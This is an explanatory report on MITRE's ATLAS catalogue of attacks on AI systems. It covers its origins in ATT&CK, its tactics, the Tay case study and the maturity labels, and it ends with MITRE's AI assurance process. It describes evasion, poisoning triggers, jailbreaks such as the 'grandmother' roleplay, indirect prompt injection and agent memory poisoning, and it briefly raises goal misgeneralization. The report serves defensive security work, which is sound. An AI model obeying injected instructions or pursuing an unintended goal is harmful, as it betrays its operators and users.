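# MITRE ATLAS and whether a catalogue of attacks can describe AI risk

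## What are MITRE and ATLAS, and where did ATLAS come from?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base of attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. MITRE, the American non-profit company that maintains it, takes the entries from real-world attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. MITRE (2023) intends ATLAS for security analysts and AI developers, who can use it to assess threats, rehearse attacks and report new ones.

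Each ATLAS entry describes an action by an adversary, meaning a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or to misuse it. ATLAS is an attacker-centred taxonomy because it lists these actions under headings that name the adversary's aims. MITRE took the design from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks.

### MITRE and the agencies that pay it

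MITRE began in 1958 as a not-for-profit company that would advise government agencies, military and civilian, on systems engineering, the work of making many separate pieces of equipment and software function together. Its early projects, as MITRE (2026) recounts, included the first air defense system of the United States. Today it runs six federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC does long-term research for a government agency, its sponsor, but an outside contractor runs it: a university, another non-profit organization or a commercial firm. There are few of them. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report of the Congressional Research Service, counts 41 as of February 2026 and lists what each spent. MITRE's six are these:

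| Center | Sponsor | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | 1,431.7 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security Administration | 281.2 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | 250.3 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Department of Health and Human Services | 248.8 |
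| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Department of Transportation | 163.8 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.6 |

That comes to about $2.4 billion, three-fifths of it at the Defense Department's center. The company's own profile gives revenue only for fiscal 2021, when it was $2.1 billion. The years differ, but the figures are close enough to suggest that MITRE has no other large source of income and that the US government provides almost all of its funding.

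The arrangement goes back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers but its own rules on pay and hiring made them hard to recruit. Many of those rules do not bind contractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, now sets the terms for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC must meet a long-term need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. It gets more access to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data than a normal contract allows. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and it may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. Gallo points out that the ban on competing covers the center but not its parent organization. Contracts last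 up to five years, and sponsors often renew them. MITRE has run the aviation center since 1990.

Those restrictions are a large part of why agencies go to MITRE for advice. An adviser with no product to sell has less reason to steer an agency toward a particular product, and suppliers can show it confidential data with less fear that a rival will benefit. MITRE (2025) makes this argument about itself, and its chief executive, Mark Peters, calls the company a "neutral, trusted intermediary" in ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE CEO Mark Peters Interview on the Role of FFRDCs*.

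Some doubt that the government needs such a body. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, a trade association of firms that sell services to the government, which holds that private companies now do systems engineering as well as FFRDCs or better. The complaint applies to MITRE because four of its six centers are in the systems engineering category, though the council's members would stand to win the work. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, agreed in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services, but it still saw sound reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, including access to confidential competitive information. That access probably matters for a catalogue of attacks too, since a company that has been attacked may be willing to tell MITRE about it but is unlikely to want to tell a competitor.

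### ATT&CK and the language of intrusion

ATT&CK grew out of war games. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside a working part of its corporate network, where staff could test ways of detecting intruders. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) call the premise "assume breach" in *MITRE ATT&CK*. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in and tried to notice the intruder sooner.

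Adam Pennington, who leads the ATT&CK project, describes one such exercise in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. At MITRE's site in Fort Meade, Maryland, in 2013, a red team played the intruders, a blue team defended, and a white team watched. The observers noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real intruders, but when they asked for changes, they found they had no common language to explain what they wanted. So they took scenarios from data on actual attacks, and the exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet that listed intrusion techniques in one vocabulary. MITRE had a first ATT&CK model by September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

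ATLAS uses the terms *tactic* and *technique* throughout. A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of pursuing it. For example, someone who has just broken into a network wants to learn its layout, a tactic that ATT&CK calls Discovery. One technique for this is to read the network settings of the machine they already control, which they can do on Windows with the command ipconfig.

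ATT&CK helped defenders partly by giving them shared terms. Portland State University's *Adversary Models* explains to students that without agreed terms, one analyst might write "lateral movement" and another "network pivot" for the same thing, moving from one compromised machine to the next, and nobody could match findings across cases or teams. MITRE's own teams also used the shared list. The red team picked techniques from it to imitate, and the blue team measured how many it had caught. The catalogue spread widely outside MITRE. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2020 survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security firm McAfee in which more than 80 percent of companies used ATT&CK.

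The ipconfig command also illustrates a limit that Strom and colleagues acknowledge. Network administrators run it all the time for innocent reasons. ATT&CK lists it because intruders have used it, but an alarm at every use would overwhelm a security team with false alerts. Much the same is true of logging in with a valid account. The catalogue assumes that an adversary is present, so an analyst who sees a listed technique needs context before concluding that there is one.

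### How people attack machine learning

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Instead of writing out rules, engineers give a program a large number of examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The result is called a *model*. Machine learning allows attacks that have no close counterpart in an ordinary network. A conventional vulnerability is usually a mistake in a particular product, and the vendor can patch it. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the introduction to the first version of the catalogue, attributes the weaknesses of machine learning to "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms". These weaknesses therefore tend to reappear from one product to the next.

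**Evasion** is the oldest worry. The adversary alters the input to a finished model, without changing the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, a few harmless-looking additions can get a malicious file past a virus filter, and a doctored image can pass a face check. According to MITRE, an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, one of the cases in ATLAS, led to losses of more than $77 million.

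**Poisoning** happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The adversary slips bad examples into the training data, and the model learns from them. It may become less accurate in general, or it may fail only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture.

In **model theft**, the adversary copies the model, either by taking the file or by sending the model many questions and training a substitute on the answers. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that, in the company's experience, theft leads to evasion. This is because someone who has a copy can try thousands of altered inputs in private and use only the one that works.

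**Extraction of private data** is possible because models retain traces of their training data. An adversary who asks well-chosen questions can sometimes recover a passage of the training text or learn that a particular person's medical record was in the data.

**Prompt injection** is the newest of the five and affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. An adversary can therefore hide an instruction in an email or a web page, and a model that reads it may carry it out. Users can also try it directly, such as by asking a chatbot to play a grandmother who tells bedtime stories containing forbidden information. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, compares this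 with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, but prompt injection exploits the same ability to follow ordinary-language instructions that makes a language model useful, and the piece concludes that a complete fix is unlikely.

Government terminology is broadly similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a new draft taxonomy in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) lists evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse among its keywords, and classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST,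 2026). In place of "artificial intelligence", the draft uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the official term in US executive agencies and implies no particular level of capability.

### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

University researchers had been publishing attacks on machine learning since 2004, but companies paid little attention. When Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and security analysts especially tended to regard the danger as futuristic. The sample was small and Microsoft sells security products, but there was other evidence that the danger was already present. MITRE pointed out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all had systems "tricked, evaded, or misled" in the previous three years, as Help Net Security's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning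 systems* reported at the time.

On 22 October 2020, the two organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of known attacks on machine learning. MITRE lists eleven partners that contributed: IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the security companies Deep Instinct and Two Six Labs, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, the universities of Toronto and Cardiff, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which is an FFRDC.

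Microsoft wrote in the announcement, "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec [information security] problem." The partners therefore designed the matrix for security analysts, who already knew ATT&CK, and gave it the same layout so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new framework. They included only attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against systems in commercial use. They also kept conventional methods such as phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords), because real attackers combine these with newer ones. Microsoft had a separate document for engineers and policymakers, a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes that it had written with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

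These choices were sensible for the purpose. They also determined what could count as an entry, because a table laid out like ATT&CK has a place for an attack and the aim behind it, and the partners were not looking for anything else.

In spring 2021 Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined MITRE and Microsoft in preparing version 2.0 of the matrix, which they renamed ATLAS. In MITRE's account of the change, Christina Liaghati, an operations manager at the company, explains that the matrix needed a stronger name for more people to adopt it. The public website opened in June 2021. According to MITRE's release notes (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics still came from ATT&CK.

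### Security, safety and failures without an attacker

Security is protection against people who intend harm. Safety is protection against harm from any cause, including malice. If a car's camera system misreads a stop sign because a prankster put tape on it, that is a security failure, and also a safety failure because people may get hurt. Snow covering half the sign could cause the same misreading and the same danger, but no attacker is involved, so a classification based on attackers' aims has no category for it.

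Some failures of AI systems are harder to place than either, because the system appears to be pursuing a goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training signal was correct. Nobody has tampered with the data or the input, but the resulting behavior can look much like the work of an adversary. Can a catalogue that lists only adversaries' actions record such a failure? If not, how much of the risk from AI does it leave out?

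## How does ATLAS describe an attack, and how complete is its catalogue?

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file that security software can read directly. The July 2026 edition of the file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), describes what adversaries do in terms of tactics and techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are measures defenders can take, and case studies, each of which describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. To write up an attack, an analyst picks the technique that matches each of the adversary's steps and notes the tactic it served.

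### The sixteen tactics

In the rough order of an attack, the tactics are:

| Tactic | What the adversary wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack, such as which models a company uses |
| Resource Development | The means to carry it out, such as accounts, computing power or stolen tools |
| Initial Access | A first foothold in the system |
| AI Model Access | Some way to reach the model, from a public product to full knowledge of its internals |
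| Execution | To run malicious code |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold through restarts and password changes |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | To escape detection by security software that uses AI |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Knowledge of the system and the network around it |
| Lateral Movement | To get from the first foothold to other parts of the system |
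| Collection | Models, data and other material worth stealing or using later |
| AI Attack Staging | To tailor the attack to the particular model |
| Command and Control | To direct the systems already compromised |
| Exfiltration | To get stolen material out |
| Impact | To disrupt or destroy the system, or erode confidence in it |

Few attacks involve all sixteen tactics, and the order varies. MITRE wrote two of them, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, for ATLAS. The other fourteen still have ATT&CK's reference numbers.

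ATLAS includes AI Model Access because many AI systems are open to anyone. Someone who wants to study a company's payroll server has to break in first, but can study its chatbot just by asking it questions. That isn't an intrusion, so a catalogue of intrusions had no heading for it. AI Attack Staging covers preparation against a particular model, such as training a similar one to practice on. Much of this can happen on the adversary's own computers, and MITRE warns that such offline work is hard to defend against.

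ATLAS has begun to diverge from ATT&CK. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS still had the single old tactic in July. This is a small nuisance so far, but the shared layout will become less useful if the two keep diverging.

### Techniques and their labels

Each technique has a number, a name, and a description that usually begins with some version of "Adversaries may". Many also have sub-techniques. LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection, for example, has three: Direct, when the adversary types the instruction as a user; Indirect, when the instruction is in other material the model processes; and Triggered, when the instruction takes effect only after an event, such as an incoming email, activates an AI agent.

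The same technique can serve different tactics. For example, an adversary might jailbreak a model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules, in order to obtain forbidden text. MITRE classifies this as Defense Evasion because the adversary is getting past the model's defenses. If the adversary instead wants the model to operate tools for them, the tactic is Privilege Escalation, because they are gaining permissions they did not have. An analyst who sees only the jailbreak has to infer the tactic from what came next.

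MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to, which it calls platforms. The four platforms are Predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast, such as malware detectors), Generative AI (systems that produce text or images), Agentic AI (systems that take actions through software tools) and Enterprise (ordinary business computing). Of the first 77 techniques in the July 2026 file, 23 have only the Enterprise label. They include phishing, using stolen accounts, and searching a compromised machine for passwords. A security team that defends well against ordinary intruders therefore already deals with a good part of ATLAS.

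Only three of the 77 apply to predictive systems alone, although research on attacking machine learning began with such systems. The three are Evade AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data (preparing the altered inputs that evasion requires), and Discover AI Model Ontology (finding out what categories a model can recognize).

The *maturity* label is newer. It records how much evidence there is that a technique works, on a scale that MITRE introduced in September 2025. The definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) are these:

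- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a real adversary has used it in an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

ATLAS rates LLM Jailbreak as Realized and LLM Prompt Self-Replication as Demonstrated. In self-replication, a malicious prompt causes a model to repeat the prompt in its output, so that it can spread to other models. ATLAS rates Invert AI Model as only Feasible. This technique reconstructs private training data from the confidence scores that some models attach to their answers.

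Mitigations in ATLAS are defensive measures, such as cleaning training data before use or limiting how many questions one user can send. ATLAS links each mitigation to the techniques it counters. It listed 26 mitigations in September 2025.

### The Tay chatbot, step by step

One of ATLAS's earliest case studies concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with the public. Within a day, a group of users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack.

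In ATLAS terms the attack has four steps:

| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The adversaries wrote to Tay on Twitter, as any user could | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| Their messages entered the data from which Tay learned | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data |
| They sent abusive language repeatedly, and this shifted what Tay learned | Persistence | Training Data Poisoning |
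| Tay abused other users, and Microsoft withdrew it | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity |

The label "supply chain" normally suggests a component that someone tampered with before the customer received it. Here it refers to Tay's training data, which came from its users, and anyone who could send Tay a message could contribute. The users' foothold was a place in that data, and they didn't need to get into Microsoft's network to gain it.

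The Tay attack is also listed under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a hold on a system through interruptions, even though the abuse lasted less than a day. In an ordinary network, this might mean leaving behind a hidden account. Poisoned data can have a similar effect because, as MITRE points out, the behavior it causes may remain in the trained model after the data itself is gone. If Microsoft had only blocked the abusive accounts, Tay might still have repeated what it had learned from them.

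The breakdown is useful because it shows a defender several places to intervene. Microsoft could have filtered messages before Tay learned from them, limited how much any group of users could influence it, or had people review each update before it took effect. A company building a product that learns from its customers can check the same points, even if the product isn't a chatbot and doesn't involve Twitter.

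But the labels involve judgment. The last step could just as well go under External Harms, a technique with sub-techniques for harm to a company's reputation and harm to users. Training Data Poisoning also fits only part of what went wrong. Users got some of Tay's worst posts by telling it to repeat their words. Tay did not have to learn anything to produce those, so cleaner training data would not have stopped them.

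The case study format also treats the users as a single adversary with a plan. Some did coordinate, but others probably joined in for fun or were just rude. If the users had all been rude without any plan, Tay would have learned much the same thing, but there would have been no attack for ATLAS to record.

### How large is the catalogue?

ATLAS has grown a lot, though published figures differ on how much. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the notes for the first public release, lists 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists the same 30 techniques and two more case studies, one about planting backdoors in mobile apps and the other about confusing antivirus software. By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

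*MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives a count for November 2025. For May 2026, there is an index of the data file that MITRE (2026) released that month.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
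| November 2025 (Vectra AI) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (index) | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |

The last two rows are less certain than the others because they don't come from MITRE's own release notes, but the July 2026 file is consistent with them. It contains 77 techniques and 66 sub-techniques, numbered up to T0090, and refers to further techniques numbered as high as T0115. If every number from T0091 to T0115 is in use, there are 102 techniques.

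EC-Council, a company that trains security professionals, gives a much higher figure of 170 techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. It probably counted sub-techniques as well. Including them can nearly double the total, so this is the first thing to check when comparing two figures for the size of ATLAS.

If the May figure is right, MITRE added about as many techniques in the eight months after September 2025 (35) as it had in the previous four years (36). Part of this growth reflects changes in what MITRE lists rather than AI systems becoming easier to attack. MITRE carried over some ordinary methods from ATT&CK, such as Process Discovery (looking at what programs are running on a machine). It also divided old entries more finely. For example, Cost Harvesting (running up a victim's computing bill) has been in ATLAS since 2021, but its three sub-techniques date from March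 2026.

The entries also differ greatly in importance, though they all count equally in a simple total. One sub-technique is reading the technical blog of a company the attacker intends to target, and another is tampering with a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

### How attacks get into it

MITRE finds most of this material with outside help. Since 2024, much of it has come through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does security research with member companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists sixteen participants. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The others are mostly security and technology companies, such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Fujitsu, Siemens and Microsoft, along with a hospital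 operator, HCA Healthcare.

By the end of the phase that concluded in April 2026, the project had helped update ATLAS with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also set up a new process for outsiders to propose entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

The members probably report more about attacks on finished products than about problems that arise in a developer's laboratory. Microsoft is the only member among the best-known developers of large models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all absent. A bank, for example, is well placed to notice attacks on its customer chatbot, but it rarely sees how a supplier trained the model behind it.

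Other entries come from single companies. In September 2025, MITRE published fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that it had developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Nearly all concern agents, and they cover actions such as planting false memories in an agent, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. Vectra AI counts fourteen and dates them to October. In the September release, MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

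Zenity and several Secure AI members have a commercial interest in the subject. That doesn't make the techniques wrong, and companies that study agents for a living are likely to find the agents' weaknesses first. But ATLAS may gain entries fastest where someone has a product to sell. MITRE has no such product, so its review of each proposal matters more than a vendor's would.

The monthly schedule is too slow when something new spreads quickly, so MITRE has also started publishing rapid-response reports. The first was about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. Sundar (2026) announced it in February in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. MITRE's team matched each step of incidents involving OpenClaw to an ATLAS technique and mapped how the adversaries got from one step to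 the next. The team then identified *chokepoints*, techniques the adversaries relied on, which a defender who can't block everything can block first.

The OpenClaw report shows how a common list lets analysts compare two attacks as sequences of ATLAS techniques. But the chokepoints it identifies depend on which incidents were sampled. If the incidents that became public were the clumsy ones, the steps they shared may be typical only of clumsy adversaries.

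### Does it wait for attacks to happen?

One complaint about a catalogue like this is that it can only describe attacks that have already happened, so defenders who rely on it are always preparing for the last one. The maturity labels allow a rough check. For the techniques numbered up to T0090 in the July 2026 file, and their sub-techniques, they come out as follows:

| | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
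|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 37 | 36 | 4 | 77 |
| Sub-techniques | 20 | 35 | 11 | 66 |
| Both | 57 | 71 | 15 | 143 |

Only 40 percent of the entries are included because a real adversary has used them. Half are based on red-team exercises and demonstrations, and about a tenth on research alone, so the complaint is mostly wrong about what MITRE accepts. The 2020 matrix was limited to attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted against commercial systems, but MITRE has clearly relaxed that rule.

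The entries about agents are based even less on real attacks. Fifteen of the 143 entries apply only to agentic systems, and only three of these are Realized. All three concern tools that an agent uses, and the description of one mentions a tool that secretly copied its users' emails to an adversary. The other twelve are warnings based on what researchers have managed to do.

ATLAS is still slow to add some attacks, even well-known ones. Programmers were using the name "prompt injection" by September 2022, but ATLAS's entry for it dates from October 2023. Its entry for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which the adversary imitates the face or voice of someone the victim trusts, dates from April 2026. Two years earlier, the engineering firm Arup had reportedly lost $25 million to people who faked its chief financial officer on a video call. MITRE already had broader entries for phishing and, from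 October 2025, for making deepfakes. But a security team relying only on ATLAS in 2024 would have had little specific warning about a fraud that was already costing companies millions. Monthly releases should shorten such delays.

Deepfake-Assisted Phishing also shows a problem with the labels. MITRE rates it Feasible, the grade for techniques that have worked only in research, yet its description cites ten reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. This may be because Realized requires an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system, and the reported frauds used AI to target people. But MITRE rates ordinary phishing as Realized, so it doesn't seem to apply that definition strictly, and the Feasible label may just be out of date.

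Secure AI has added a filter to the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by maturity. A team with little time might reasonably hide everything that is only Feasible, and would then miss one of the most expensive frauds in the catalogue.

Realized techniques are probably undercounted as well. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks, and some never notice them. MITRE has set up a scheme for sharing incident reports confidentially, which may help. Until more companies report attacks, it is safer to take "Demonstrated" to mean that no real attack is on record, rather than that none has happened.

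### What is missing?

It is harder to judge what ATLAS lacks, because no complete list of attacks exists to compare it with. One partial check is the 2025 top-ten list of risks for applications built on large language models, which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issued in November 2024. Seven of the ten have an obvious counterpart in ATLAS: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, poisoning, leaks of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), weaknesses in the databases that models search, and excessive consumption of computing resources. An eighth, improper handling of a model's output, is partly covered by LLM Response Rendering, in which the adversary gets the user's software to send out private data when it displays the model's reply.

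The remaining two are excessive agency (giving a system more freedom or permissions than it needs) and misinformation (confident wrong answers). Adversaries can exploit both, and ATLAS has techniques for some of the ways to do so, but neither is an attack in itself. On this evidence, ATLAS covers the well-known attacks on language models well. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the two organizations draw on much the same research and cite each other's work. For example, ATLAS refers to the OWASP list in its entry on resource-intensive queries. Anything the whole field had overlooked would be missing from both.

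A clearer weakness is that ATLAS describes methods in much more detail than consequences. Craft Adversarial Data has five sub-techniques that distinguish, for example, between an adversary who can see inside a model and one who can only send it questions. External Harms also has five: financial harm, reputational harm, harm to users, societal harm, and theft of AI intellectual property. The description of societal harm is one sentence long, and its only example is exposing children to vulgar content, although the same heading could also cover an attack that shut off a city's water.

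ATLAS's focus on how attacks work is reasonable for security analysts, who need that information to stop them. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which attacks matter most. The maturity labels don't show this either, because they grade the evidence that a technique works, and a well-documented technique may do little damage.

ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, but adversaries also use AI to attack ordinary systems, and ATT&CK has begun to cover those attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release of 13 October 2026 added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks. It also added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. That part of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which makes it several times larger than ATLAS.

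The two catalogues overlap. ATLAS has its own entries for adversaries who use AI as a tool, including one for obtaining generative models and one for using a language model to trick people into revealing secrets. An analyst investigating an intruder who used an AI assistant will therefore need to check both catalogues, and may find similar behavior under different names.

### What defenders do with it

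The simplest use of ATLAS is *threat modeling*. Before a company launches an AI system, its engineers go through the techniques, ask which could work against their design, and decide what to do about each. The platform labels speed this up, since a team with a simple image classifier can skip most of the material on agents. MITRE's Navigator tool displays the tactics and techniques as a grid that a team can annotate, for example to mark the techniques it has defenses against. Teams can also load the data into their security software or use another MITRE tool to ask an AI agent questions about it.

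Another use is *threat emulation*, in which a team attacks its own system with known techniques to see whether its defenses work. MITRE's red and blue teams used the first version of ATT&CK this way. According to Cunningham and Dotter, Secure AI has begun to write playbooks for testing AI systems in the same way, starting with prompt injection against the kind of chatbot a company might provide for its staff or customers. A team can swap in different models and repeat the test whenever it changes supplier. The project plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating such exercises.

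Emulation is more demanding than threat modelling. A threat model can record that a company has a filter against malicious prompts, but only a test will show whether the filter stops any.

The consultancy Thoughtworks thinks ATLAS can help make AI systems safer. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick, and suggests ATLAS as a remedy. Still, Thoughtworks puts ATLAS in its "Assess" category, which is for things worth exploring and ranks below those it thinks companies should try or adopt. Its view also comes from experience with clients, which is useful evidence but can't separate the effect of ATLAS from that of spending more time on security, since a team that works through any long list of attacks is likely to notice something.

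A better test would be to give similar systems to teams with and without ATLAS, attack every system in the same way, and compare how many attacks succeed. Including some attacks that aren't in the catalogue would help show whether a long checklist makes people less alert to anything not on it.

Companies often measure their defenses by coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques they have some way to detect. Two case studies from the center where Sundar directs research give some reason for caution about this measure. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* looked at 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't reveal how deep or how good the detection is. The other, on the behavior of an intruder called Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage can hide gaps, because a technique can be carried out in several ways and a rule may catch only one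 of them.

The same problem is likely to be worse for ATLAS. The operating system limits how an attacker can carry out an ordinary intrusion technique, but a prompt injection can be worded in endless ways. A company that has marked LLM Prompt Injection as covered may have blocked little more than the examples it knew about.

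## What does MITRE's AI assurance work do for federal agencies?

ATLAS is only part of the advice on AI that MITRE gives the US government. An agency that buys an AI system also needs to know whether the system will do its job, whether staff will use it properly, and what will happen when it makes a mistake. MITRE calls this wider subject AI assurance. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) defines it as finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, so that the system does its job and benefits its stakeholders.

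That definition covers security, safety, privacy, equity and accountability, and even small faults that only make a system less useful. It does not mention an adversary. The process draws on standards for risk management and functional safety, including those for medical devices and industrial machinery, where engineers worry mostly about broken parts and human error.

MITRE's assurance work is partly a response to public distrust of AI. In a survey by MITRE and the Harris Poll, only 48 percent of Americans thought AI was safe and secure, and 78 percent worried about malicious use. Most also had reservations about AI in self-driving cars, government benefits and healthcare, where errors can do serious harm even without malicious use.

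### From a mission to an assurance plan

The process has four steps. A team completes them before the agency puts the system into use, and repeats them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The team starts by describing the problem the agency wants to solve, the proposed system, and its expected effects. They ask how the system will interact with its surroundings and with other systems, how people might misuse it, and what has gone wrong with similar systems. Robbins and colleagues emphasize discovery because engineers understand the risks of AI less well than those of machinery, and because some of the risks depend on how people react to the system.

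Next, the team ranks the risks by severity, likelihood and how much risk the people affected will tolerate. At this stage the estimates are rough and come from experts, published guidance and early trials. The ranking also depends on the agency's mission. For example, a language model that sometimes invents a citation is a nuisance in an office that drafts newsletters, but a serious problem in one that decides appeals over disability benefits.

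The third step is to evaluate the risks, and the tests depend on what the agency has to decide. If the agency is about to deploy the system, the team tests the algorithm by itself, then the whole system, then the system with users, and finally the system under working conditions. If the design is still on paper, the team may only show users a mock-up and see what confuses them.

Finally, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or transfer each risk. Some measures are technical, while others involve restricting access to sensitive data or training staff. The team then evaluates the system again, since a fix can introduce new faults, and records the *residual risk* that remains.

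All of this goes into an AI assurance plan, which stays with the system for its whole life. It has thirteen parts in three groups:

| Purpose | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Managing the assurance work | A list of activities; resources and deadlines; the people who carry out and approve each activity; the organization's AI policies and what they imply |
| Describing the system | The mission, the system and its expected uses; requirements that someone can test; an assessment of hazards and risks |
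| Keeping the system assured | Procedures for sharing information, controlling versions, making changes, handling problems, monitoring, and testing |

The third group is there because an AI system can get worse after delivery even if no one changes it. MITRE (2024) lists "model drift" among the inevitabilities a plan must deal with, in slides about its assurance laboratory. Drift happens when the world no longer resembles the data the model learned from.

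### Who accepts the remaining risk?

In a government purchase, as Robbins and colleagues describe it, the program office that runs the purchase, rather than MITRE, is responsible for the assurance plan and works on it with the vendor. Independent testers check the risks and the fixes, and a regulator decides whether to authorize deployment. After that, monitors watch the system and report problems to the program office and the regulator.

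Even after the assurance process, someone with stricter standards may find the residual risk too high. The person ultimately accountable may also change as the system moves from development into use, and each new owner may assume that the previous one checked. The plan names who is responsible for what, but this helps only if someone updates the names at every handover.

Deciding what counts as acceptable can be even harder. Robbins and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to certify a drone whose flight software uses AI. The company can follow existing aviation guidelines for conventional software, but the AI components need new ones, so regulators have to work out what rules are missing. An assurance plan can organize the company's evidence, but it can't determine how much evidence is enough.

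### A robot that takes vital signs

MITRE tried the process on five systems: a tool for searching policies, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system, and a hospital robot. MITRE describes the robot in the most detail, though it doesn't name an agency that asked for it.

A clinician would give the prototype robot a task, and it would find the right patient in the right room, measure the patient's vital signs with a camera, and enter them in the medical records. MITRE's team was particularly concerned that the robot might mistake one patient for another, so that somebody received the wrong treatment, or that it might get lost and delay care. The team also wanted the robot to avoid annoying people, for example by wasting their time, because it would be useless unless patients and clinicians accepted it.

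The team designed the software so that mistaken identity would require several unlikely, independent failures. To reduce the risk of the robot getting lost, they added a separate positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS, to check the robot's estimate of its location. They then repeated the process and found 58 risks in the completed system, including new ways the added parts could fail. After tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, they judged the risks adequately controlled, though they still saw parts to improve.

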